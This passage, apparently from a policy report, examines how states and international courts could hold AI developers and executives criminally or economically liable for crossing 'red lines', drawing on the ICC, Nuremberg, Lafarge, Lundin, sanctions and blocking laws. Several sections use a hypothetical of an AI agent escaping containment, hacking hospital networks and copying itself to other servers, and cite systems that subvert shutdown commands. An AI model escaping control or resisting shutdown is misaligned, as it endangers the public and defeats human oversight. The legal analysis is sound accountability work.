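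Prosecutors who can't reach the responsible executive sometimes arrest a local employee instead. In 2016 Brazilian police held Facebook's vice-president for Latin America overnight because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drug case. WhatsApp said it did not have them. Similarly, the head of an AI developer's sales office in Paris or Sydney would know little about how engineers in San Francisco contain their agents. Arresting that person would put pressure on the company, but it would punish someone who could not have prevented the red line from being crossed.

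Prosecutors must also choose between announcing a warrant and keeping it secret. Nobody had announced a warrant for Durov, which is probably why he flew to Paris. An announced warrant, like the one Musk may face, works more like a travel ban, since the executive avoids the countries that would enforce it. That is a mild penalty for someone who can run the company by video call, but every other executive in the industry can see it.

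## An international crime or court for AI executives

An American executive who stays at home can avoid a foreign trial as long as the US government refuses to extradite, and it can usually refuse if the conduct is not a crime in the United States. Countries could close this gap by agreeing on a crime that all of them must punish, or by creating a court that can step in when the executive's own country does nothing. They have done both for war crimes, and have partly done the first for chemical weapons.

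### What the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has existed since 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute. It has roughly 120 member states, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not members. It can try people only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, which is a serious illegal use of force by one state against another.

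A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the ICC, or the court's prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval. Unless the Security Council made the referral, the crime must have happened in a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction, or the accused must be a citizen of one. The ICC could therefore claim jurisdiction over an American executive if an army used his company's product in a massacre in a member state, even though the United States is not a member. The United States, however, has imposed sanctions on ICC officials for pursuing Americans and Israelis.

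Under the principle of complementarity, national courts have priority over the ICC. The ICC must turn down a case if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless that state is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. An inquiry meant to shield the suspect does not prevent the ICC from taking the case.

Three further rules matter for AI developers. Article 25 limits the court to natural persons, so it cannot try a company. France proposed including companies at the 1998 conference that drafted the Statute, but withdrew the proposal, partly because many countries had no corporate criminal liability. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the judges have read as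 virtual certainty. Article 22 bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused.

### An executive whose model helps an army

Suppose a developer licenses a target-selection model to an army, which uses it to bomb villages that its commanders know are full of civilians. The commanders have committed a war crime, and the executive who approved the contract may be their accomplice.

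Article 25 covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive who wanted the revenue and did not care about the victims probably lacks that purpose. The same article also covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga on this basis in 2014, partly for supplying weapons for an attack on a village. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) thinks that this provision may also cover a technology supplier who knowingly provides or maintains an AI system for a client that plans to use it for crimes.

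Much would depend on what the executive knew and when. Unlike a manufacturer that has shipped a crate of shells, a developer that hosts its model may see how the customer uses it and can cut the customer off. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against an executive who renewed the contract after reading credible reports of the bombings than against one who signed it before the war. A developer that installs the model on the army's own classified network may never see those reports, and some executives might prefer that arrangement for this reason.

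Article 28 also makes civilian superiors criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew of the crimes, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. The crimes must concern activities within the superior's responsibility. A customer's soldiers are not the executive's subordinates. But if the company sent its own engineers to help the army choose targets, and they knowingly took part in the bombings, the executive could be criminally responsible for their crimes even if he had not wanted the attacks.

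The case weakens if the model mistakenly marks a school as a barracks. If the commanders honestly believed the model, they did not intend to attack children, and there may be no war crime for the executive to assist. Coco points out that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. A general who ignored a record of false alarms could be guilty under that approach, but the ICC normally applies its stricter rule.

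### An executive whose model escapes

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into hospital networks in several ICC member states and causes deaths. The executive had heard warnings about its containment and let the test continue. The ICC almost certainly could not prosecute him, for several separate reasons.

The escape fits none of the four crimes. War crimes require an armed conflict. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a policy of a state or organisation, and a company trying to contain its agent has no such policy. Aggression applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action. If an agent only copied itself to another server, as campaigners fear, the case would fit these definitions even less well.

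The executive would also lack the required state of mind. He knew only that the agent might escape, while Article 30 requires awareness that the harm will happen. Coco adds that negligence, such as inadequate testing, is generally not enough under international criminal law.

The executive could not be an accomplice either, because an accomplice needs somebody else's crime. Coco argues that if a fully autonomous system acted entirely on its own, there is no crime for a human to have aided, unless the law treats machines as persons. For the same reason, the executive could not be liable as a superior under Article 28, since an agent cannot be a subordinate who commits crimes. He could be guilty as the main perpetrator if he released the agent in a war, knowing that it would attack civilians, but in that case the agent would not really have escaped.

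Member states could add a new crime to the Statute. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed one called ecocide, based on a definition that a panel of lawyers drafted in 2021. It covers unlawful or wanton acts committed in the knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. A crime with a similar standard of fault could cover an executive who ran an AI agent knowing that it was substantially likely to escape. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Christine Carpenter that would go further and impose strict liability where AI-enabled attacks count as "ultrahazardous", though he notes that this would be a significant departure for international criminal law.

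States have been slow to add crimes to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction. They listed aggression in the Rome Statute in 1998, defined it in 2010 and did not let the court try it until 2018. They also excluded aggression by citizens of non-member states unless the Security Council refers the case. If they did the same for AI, the executives of nearly all the leading developers would be exempt without such a referral.

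### Zyklon B, Flick and IG Farben

Courts tried business people under international law long before the ICC existed. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide gas, to Auschwitz and other camps. The gas had lawful uses against lice and other pests, so the case depended on whether Tesch knew that the SS was killing people with it. He denied it, but former employees testified that he had described its use on people in his business trip reports. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, after its legal adviser said that a subordinate who could not influence the deliveries was not guilty merely because he knew how the gas was being used.

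American judges at Nuremberg reached a different result in 1948 for executives further from the deliveries. The chemical company IG Farben owned a large share of the business that controlled the distribution of Zyklon B, and some of its executives sat on that business's supervisory board. The judges acquitted them over the gas because the prosecution had not proved that they knew what it was for. But they convicted 13 of the 23 defendants of other crimes, mainly plunder and the use of slave labour, including at a factory the company was building near Auschwitz. The sentences ran from one and a half to eight years, and all the defendants were free by the early 1950s.

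The steel magnate Friedrich Flick was sentenced to seven years in prison in December 1947, partly for giving money to the SS. On the slave labour charge, the judges accepted that the regime had forced most of the defendants to use the workers. They rejected that defence for Flick and one colleague in an instance where the company had itself sought more prisoners to build more railway wagons.

An AI executive could raise the same defences, ignorance and government pressure. Flick's case suggests that a developer could not blame its government for work it had sought out. The Zyklon B cases are more troubling for deterrence, because they suggest that executives may be safer if they know less about how their products are used. Tesch was sentenced to death after witnesses testified that he knew how the SS was using the gas, while the IG Farben board members went free because prosecutors could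 not prove that they knew.

The Nuremberg judges could not punish IG Farben itself, because the law they applied covered only people. The Allied powers had already seized the company by decree and later broke it up, without convicting it of anything.

### Companies before international courts

The first international court to claim jurisdiction over a company was the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN set up to try the killers of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. In 2014 it charged a Lebanese television station, Al Jadeed, and its deputy head of news, Karma Khayat, with contempt for broadcasting reports about supposed secret witnesses. The judge ruled that he could try only people, but the appeals judges overruled him, partly because Lebanon and a growing number of other countries recognise corporate crime.

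The judge acquitted the station in 2015 because the prosecution had not shown that Khayat's conduct counted as the station's. He fined Khayat €10,000, but the appeals judges acquitted her the next year. In a parallel case in 2016, the tribunal convicted a newspaper company, Akhbar Beirut, and fined it €6,000. The precedent is very small because it concerned an offence against the tribunal's own work, and the tribunal never claimed the power to try companies for Hariri's murder.

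The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would go much further, letting an African court try companies as well as people for 14 crimes, including war crimes, corruption and trafficking in hazardous waste. Article 46C would allow prosecutors to prove a company's intent by showing that the act was company policy, which can be inferred from what the company did. A company can also be held to know something even if the information is spread among several employees. This would help if one engineer had seen a strange log entry, another knew that the agent had internet access, and nobody had connected the two. But the protocol is still far short of the 15 ratifications it needs, and it too would leave out an accidental escape, because losing control of an AI would not be company policy.

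### Lafarge and Lundin

Because the international courts could not or did not act, the most important recent cases against companies over wartime crimes have been in national courts. The French cement maker Lafarge paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court found that it had paid them nearly €5.6 million and convicted it of financing terrorism, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five, and ordered both jailed immediately. The company said it was a victim of extortion, but the court replied that it could have closed the factory.

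Five weeks later an appeal court released the two men on bail and barred them from leaving France. CemNet's *Former Lafarge executives released pending Syria terrorism appeal* also reports that everyone convicted has appealed. The appeal trial is not expected to begin before 2027 (Bamba, 2026, *Syrie : verdict attendu le 19 mai sur la remise en liberté*). Lafont denies knowing about the payments.

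Penalties differ widely between national laws. French law capped Lafarge's fine for financing terrorism at €1.125 million, though the court also ordered the company and four former executives to pay €4.57 million jointly for breaking sanctions. The Standard's *French court jails Lafarge ex-CEO for funding IS in Syria* reports that Lafarge had pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to pay $778 million. The American case apparently began because one payment had passed through a New York bank, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre.

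A separate French investigation, into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity, is closer to what the ICC does. An appeal court dropped this charge in 2019 because the payments had an economic purpose (TRIAL International, *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*). France's highest criminal court reversed that decision in 2021, holding that an accomplice need only know of the crimes and help, and that companies can be accomplices (Verfassungsblog 2026). It upheld the charge again in January 2024, and the investigation is still open. The French test is much easier to meet than the ICC's, which requires that someone who aids a crime does so for the purpose of facilitating it. A French AI developer that kept serving an army it knew was committing massacres could face the same charge.

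In Sweden, prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former executives of Lundin Oil, of complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They say the men asked the Sudanese government to make its army responsible for security at an oil exploration field, and that the army then bombed civilians and burned villages. The trial ran from September 2023 to May 2026 after more than a decade of investigation, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026). Prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, and both men deny the charges. The judgment was due on 3 December, but the court has postponed it to 17 February 2027 because it needs more time to draft it (Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026)).

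Both cases concern deliberate decisions by a few people, yet the first verdict came more than ten years after the events, and more than twenty in Lundin's case. Both began in the companies' own countries, where police could search offices and question staff. A prosecutor at an international court would have to ask a government to do this.

### Borrowing from the ICC for a moratorium

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Pearce proposed the ICC as a source of ideas for a treaty in which states would agree to stop developing AI beyond a dangerous scale, for example by limiting the computing power anyone may use. Weapons treaties mostly bind governments, he argues, while this one would have to bind companies and researchers, so its drafters should study the main international body that enforces obligations on private persons.

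Pearce worries most about a company that breaks the limit in a lenient country and sells the result in a strict one. No single country can inspect what a company does everywhere, so he wants international oversight and penalties. Under the principle of complementarity, the country where the company did the work would investigate first, and the international body would step in only if that country failed to do so genuinely. Because a developer's staff, data centres and headquarters may be in different countries, Pearce also wants to borrow the duties of cooperation in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which require members to help the International Criminal Court gather evidence and arrest suspects.

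Pearce acknowledges that the ICC tries people, while companies are the more likely target of an AI treaty, and that the crimes it tries may seem far more heinous than training an oversized model. The court is often criticized even for the work it was designed to do, and he thinks states are unlikely ever to put AI development under an international criminal court. He also assumes that governments have already agreed on a moratorium, which is the hardest part. He therefore wants to borrow mostly the court's procedure, with penalties closer to the fines in the EU's AI Act than to prison.

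Complementarity lets a government keep a case by doing very little, a weakness he does not discuss. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had committed war crimes against prisoners in Iraq. British investigators had examined thousands of allegations, and their main inquiries had led to no prosecutions. The prosecutor still closed the matter because she could not conclude that Britain had shielded the suspects. An American inquiry into a developer that ended without charges would probably pass the same test.

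States also cooperate less reliably than Part 9 suggests. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, and Hungary did not arrest Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, although the ICC had issued warrants for both. The court has no police of its own. In more than twenty years it has convicted about ten people of its main crimes, none of them for running a business. An AI court with the same powers could threaten executives with a severe penalty, but they would be very unlikely to suffer it.

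### A duty to prosecute or extradite

States could instead agree by treaty to write the crime into their own laws and try suspects in their own courts. In its full form, such a treaty defines an offence, obliges every member to make it a crime, and requires a member that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite them or to submit the case to its prosecutors. The conventions against hijacking (1970) and torture (1984) both work this way. The suspect then has no safe country among the members, and dual criminality is no longer an obstacle to extradition because the act is a crime in all of them.

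The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Members must also give one another legal assistance, but they have no duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all UN members to pass and enforce effective laws against private parties that make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or that help or finance such efforts. It has no extradition clause either. The resolution needed no ratification, but the United States and China would both have to agree to a similar one on AI.

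The closest existing treaty for AI is the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which the United States, Australia and most European states have joined. It requires members to criminalise hacking and to prosecute citizens they refuse to extradite because of their nationality. But it covers only intentional access by human beings, so, like national hacking laws, it does not cover an AI agent's accidental break-in.

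### How well states have kept such promises

Countries have a mixed record of adopting the measures required of them, even against conduct that nobody defends. More than twenty years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, only about three-fifths of its members had reported laws covering all the basic measures the treaty organisation looks for. Nearly every country has sent the UN at least one report under Resolution 1540, but the resolution's committee has found evidence of only about half the measures it tracks.

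Some governments have used these laws or related ones. A Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas, and he eventually received 16 and a half years in prison. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted and fined three companies for exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences. American prosecutors used the US chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out that conviction in 2014, which shows the risk of wording an offence too broadly.

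The best comparison for companies is probably the OECD's 1997 anti-bribery convention. It requires its members, including the United States and most other rich countries, to punish companies and people who bribe foreign officials. Members inspect one another's enforcement and publish the results, but many have never punished anyone for the offence. The United States, long the most active enforcer, paused new cases for several months in 2025 because President Trump thought its anti-bribery law put American companies at a disadvantage. A government that fears losing an AI race would have a similar reason to be lenient with its developers.

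A duty to prosecute can be enforced against a state, though slowly. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium sued Senegal under the torture convention, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ordered it to try him without further delay or extradite him. A special court in Dakar sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. Belgium could sue because both countries had accepted the clause of the convention that gives the court jurisdiction over disputes. The United States and China opted out of that clause.

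The duty also only requires a government to submit the case to its prosecutors in good faith. They may decide the evidence is too weak, and a foreign government that disagrees can do little about it. Like complementarity, a duty to prosecute works best against governments that are merely negligent.

### What the draft AI treaties contain

Draft treaties have so far concentrated on what states should stop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Leading developers have since far exceeded that limit. Each state would have to prohibit such systems, declare its large concentrations of chips, investigate credible threats, protect whistleblowers and report suspected offenders to the Security Council. Miotti drew partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention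 but left out its duty to enact criminal laws, and his draft has no duty to prosecute or extradite. It requires only "appropriate measures" of enforcement, which a small fine might satisfy. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, covers human rights and risk management and doesn't require criminal penalties either.

A limit on computing power would make a good basis for a crime because it avoids most of the problems with escaped agents. An executive who approves a training run does so intentionally and knows roughly how much computation it will use, so prosecutors would not have to prove that he foressaw an accident. He would be guilty even if the model turned out to be harmless, however, so the offence is fair only if the limit is clear and states have good reasons for it. A duty to pass a containment test before running an agent could work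 in the same way.

The heaviest proposed penalties are in a national bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026. It covers AI systems that surpass human intelligence or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the government could dissolve an offending company and imprison the people in charge for up to 20 years. The bill would also direct the US government to seek similar laws abroad. If other countries passed them, the offence would meet the usual requirements for extradition. The definition of the offence would still have to hold up in court, and experts disagree about what it means to surpass human intelligence. Gizmodo calls the bill a long shot under the current administration.

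## How the developer's own government responds

No treaty specifies how a developer's home state should respond when another government freezes the developer's assets or summons its executives. The home state can cooperate by punishing the developer too, yield by changing its own policy, shield the developer from the penalty, or retaliate against the state that imposed it. The state considering the penalty has to predict the response before it acts, and a wrong prediction can harm it.

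### Cooperating, on the home state's terms

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the next year, but Germany's constitution bars extraditing German citizens to countries outside the EU.

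German prosecutors also pursued the same conduct. They collected €1 billion from Volkswagen in 2018, of which €5 million was a fine and the rest was profit from the cheating. They charged Winterkorn in 2019, and his trial began in 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four other former managers and sentenced two to prison.

Germany had its own reasons to act, because Volkswagen had sold about 2.5 million of the cars there and the deception broke German law. An AI developer's home state might have similar reasons, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack domestic hospitals as easily as foreign ones. But the home state decides how fast to move, and in Volkswagen's case the Braunschweig verdicts came almost ten years after the scandal broke.

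Cooperation between rivals is more fragile. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang that had extorted American companies, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the two governments stopped sharing evidence. Russia prosecuted the men mainly for card fraud. In 2025 a court sentenced four of them to five years but released them because of the time they had already spent in custody.

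### Yielding: the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best-known case of a government giving way concerns Chinese hacking to help companies compete. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into the networks of a steelworkers' union and five companies, including US Steel and Westinghouse. The officers stayed in China, and none has stood trial. The Chinese government called the charges fabricated and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

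In April 2015 Obama signed the order on harmful cyber activity that the Treasury later used against Operation Zero. In late August the Washington Post reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi Jinping was due in Washington a few weeks later, and Beijing sent a senior security official ahead of him for talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage, and Washington shelved the sanctions.

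In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it believed to be based in China had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten a month by spring 2016. But most of the drop came before the agreement, starting around the middle of 2014. That timing fits the view that the indictment mattered, but it fits two other explanations equally well. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under tighter control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. FireEye itself attributed the drop to several causes. It could also count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the drop may reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

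The improvement didn't last. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's terms, and in December prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers with a long campaign of commercial theft. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping its promise.

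Washington threatened companies, and Beijing made the concession. Beijing could keep its promise by giving orders because the hackers worked for it, unlike the staff of a private laboratory. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that threatening companies can change their government's behaviour for a year or two, but it offers little evidence about whether the companies would have changed theirs without the government's involvement.

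### Shielding: blocking laws and whether firms obey them

Home states sometimes shield a firm quietly, as Israel did when it lobbied Washington on behalf of NSO Group. They can also do so openly by passing a blocking law, which forbids companies to comply with another state's sanctions.

The EU adopted its blocking law in 1996 against American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to obey the American laws it lists, bars EU courts from enforcing judgments based on them, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying those laws can ask the European Commission for an exemption. After President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added the restored Iran sanctions to the list in August 2018.

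European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total, which had already explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, gave up a gas project there that same month. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel to avoid the dollar, but it completed only one transaction, in 2020, and they closed it three years later.

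A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows why the law has little force. Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, without giving reasons. The group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The court held that the law's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even though no American official had ordered the company to do anything. If the evidence suggested that Telekom had acted because of the sanctions, the company would have to prove otherwise. But the judges also told the German court to weigh the losses Telekom would face if it kept the customer, so a firm with enough business in America has an argument for obeying Washington.

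China adopted blocking rules in 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when the commerce ministry ordered companies to disregard American sanctions on five oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil (Yilmaz, 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*). Days earlier, China's financial regulator had reportedly told the largest banks to stop making new loans to the same refiners, though not to call in existing ones. This account comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, and Reuters could not verify it (*China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, 2026). It does fit the big state banks' earlier behaviour. According to The Business Times, they have a history of complying with American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Hong Kong officials to keep their access to dollar payments.

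The refiners behaved differently from the banks. China's private refiners have been more willing than the large state ones to defy American sanctions, which Fortune (2026) links to their depending less on the American financial system. So whether a company obeys a blocking law seems to depend mostly on what each government can do to it.

Chinese courts have started to make it more expensive for companies to follow US trade restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a case in which a Singaporean shipping line refused to carry out a contract with a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. Hikvision was on the US Entity List, but the subsidiary was not. The Shanghai Maritime Court applied Chinese law and awarded damages, even though neither party was from mainland China and they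 had chosen Singapore law.

In another case, a foreign company stopped paying a Chinese shipbuilder after Washington sanctioned the shipbuilder, still owing $11.86 million. A Nanjing court detained the company's ship. The company obtained Washington's permission to pay and deposited almost 100 million yuan to free the ship, and the two sides settled within 39 days, according to Mondaq's *首例反外国制裁侵权诉讼案及东莞中院闻泰科技案评析*.

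Both defendants had something in China that a court could reach. Casares-Lauritsen, in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, finds that liability falls mainly on companies that do more than a foreign law clearly requires, as the shipping line did. If that pattern holds, Chinese courts will mostly discourage the excessive caution that leads banks and suppliers to drop customers they could lawfully keep. That would still weaken a sanction on a Chinese AI developer, because much of a listing's effect comes from that caution.

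A government can also block its companies from giving evidence to foreign investigators. In May 2026 China's justice ministry ordered Chinese entities not to help an EU investigation into whether subsidies had unfairly advantaged the airport-scanner maker Nuctech (AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech*). It issued a similar order in August over the retailer JD.com. According to The Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026), the regulations behind these orders also provide for a "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners responsible for measures that Beijing considers improper.

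Blocking orders like these would badly damage a red-lines case. If the Commission asked a Chinese developer for the logs of an escaped agent, Beijing could make it illegal to hand them over, and the logs may be the only proof. The United States can do similar damage without a blocking order by declining to assist, as it reportedly did with the Paris prosecutors.

### Retaliating against a state that makes an arrest

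On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei and daughter of its founder, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States had asked for her extradition, alleging that she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat, and Michael Spavor, who organised trips to North Korea. It also blocked canola shipments from two large Canadian exporters for about three years.

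Meng lived under guard in one of her Vancouver houses while she fought extradition, and Kovrig and Spavor spent more than 1,000 days in detention. In September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, and Meng accepted a statement of facts according to which she had made untrue statements to the bank. She flew home, and China, which had always denied that the cases were connected, released the two men the same day.

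Canada had no dispute of its own with Huawei over Iran. It acted because a treaty obliged it to consider an American request, yet it bore most of the consequences. Soon after the arrest, Trump undercut Canada's insistence that the matter was purely legal by saying he might intervene in the case to get a better trade deal. Any state that arrests an AI executive on another state's warrant runs the same risk. If Germany arrested Musk on a French warrant, Washington might well punish Germany first.

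### Retaliating against officials and regulators

The United States has retaliated against Europeans over technology rules. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Eleven days later the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to EU taxes, fines and rules affecting American firms. It named nine possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, who had championed the Act as a commissioner, and the others ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into censorship.

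Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so the ban could only serve as a warning to his successors. It follows the same logic as punishing executives, by penalizing decision-makers personally.

The sanctions on the ICC went much further. After an executive order of February 2025, the Treasury listed the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and by the end of that year it had listed eleven judges and prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his hotel booking in France. Some European banks also refused to serve him, although no European law required it. He urged the EU to use its blocking law. Judging by its rulings, the court has not given in. In July 2025 its judges refused to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu.

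Regulators who take on an American AI developer are exposed in the same way. Their cloud storage, payment cards and office software often come from American companies, possibly including the one under investigation.

### China's trade-secret draft of October 2026

China's retaliation in 2026 has mostly been limited. In June it put ten American firms under export controls and barred 46 from government procurement, after Washington blacklisted Chinese companies (Tao and Qi, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, 2026). In August it banned six American entities from dealings with China, tightened controls on drone exports and opened a review of imported printers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) quotes the ministry calling its response "overall restrained".

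China's response to the American sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus may be more lasting. On 20 October, the day after the announcement, the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 26 October it published draft rules on foreign theft of Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let the ministry fine offenders, bar them from trade with China and new investment there, keep their staff out of the country and revoke the staff's work permits.

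The draft resembles PAIPA, the American law behind the October sanctions, but gives the ministry more discretion. It covers conduct that poses an "actual threat" to China's interests, even if no harm has occurred yet. According to National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026), the draft sets no limit on fines, no standard of evidence and no requirement to give notice before imposing measures. It does let the accused company defend itself during an investigation, which MiraclePlus says it never had the chance to do. It also lists what the company must do to get the measures lifted, including ending the infringement and paying compensation.

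Steptoe places the draft in a longer effort to keep valuable technology in China. Ten days before the draft, and before the sanctions, the government had proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of restricted exports. The draft has only ten short articles, so officials could have written it in a week as a direct reply to the sanctions, but the sanctions may only have brought forward a rule that was coming anyway.

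If the ministry adopts the draft, it could use the rules against an American laboratory whose agent copied a Chinese company's code, even by accident, since the text does not mention intent. The leading American laboratories do little business in China, so the trade ban would barely hurt them, though their suppliers and investors have more to lose.

### When a threat against a firm is believable

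An affected state has reason to carry out a threat against a foreign developer only if

V > r · C

V is the value to the affected state of punishing the developer, mainly from preventing future crossings, minus the disruption to the state's own businesses. The chance that the home state retaliates is r, and C is what the retaliation would cost the affected state. Suppose V is $300 million and the affected state expects a 20% chance of tariffs that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, less than V, so the threat of punishment is believable. If the tariffs would cost $5 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion and the developer can safely ignore the threat. The chance of punishment, q in the earlier formula for precaution, then falls to almost zero, however large the announced penalty.

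Even Washington sometimes fails this test, as it did when it held back DeepSeek's listing. The potential harm from Chinese retaliation was large, because China's export controls on rare earths had caused shortages in the American car industry within weeks in 2025, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026).

The developer can raise r by persuading its government to treat an attack on the company as an attack on the country, and lobbyists may cost less than better containment. The affected state can reduce r by choosing a milder penalty or by waiting for a moment when the home state wants something from it, as Obama's officials did before Xi's visit. It can also leave the decision to prosecutors and judges who do not consider trade. A threat is more believable when the government cannot call off the prosecution, but independent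 courts did not protect Canada from retaliation.

Retaliation also hurts the state that does it. On 17 November 2026, China threatened countermeasures over new American limits on renting chips abroad. A week later, and a day after the United States listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials until late January (Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)). The extension was probably part of the trade truce, and China evidently valued the truce more than retaliating on Apex's behalf.

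### Small states facing American or Chinese developers

A small state has the least incentive to penalize a foreign developer, because most of the benefit of deterrence goes to other countries while the retaliation falls on the state that acted. Suppose a penalty would prevent $300 million of harm worldwide. A country with 1% of the world economy might expect $3 million of that benefit. Even a 1% chance of tariffs that cost it $1 billion is an expected cost of $10 million, which should be enough to deter it.

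Canada is much larger than that, yet it gave in almost immediately in 2025. It had planned to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue from Canadian users, with a first payment of roughly $2 billion due on 30 June, most of it from American firms. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so it could have lost far more in trade than the tax was likely to raise.

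The Netherlands had a similar experience with China after its government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, in September 2025. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and in November the Dutch minister suspended the order. In May 2026 a court in Dongguan, China, agreed to hear Wingtech's suit for about 8 billion yuan against Nexperia, a related company and three individuals, including its chief executive, for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to Mondaq. Managers who obey a small state's order against a Chinese firm may thus be held personally liable in China.

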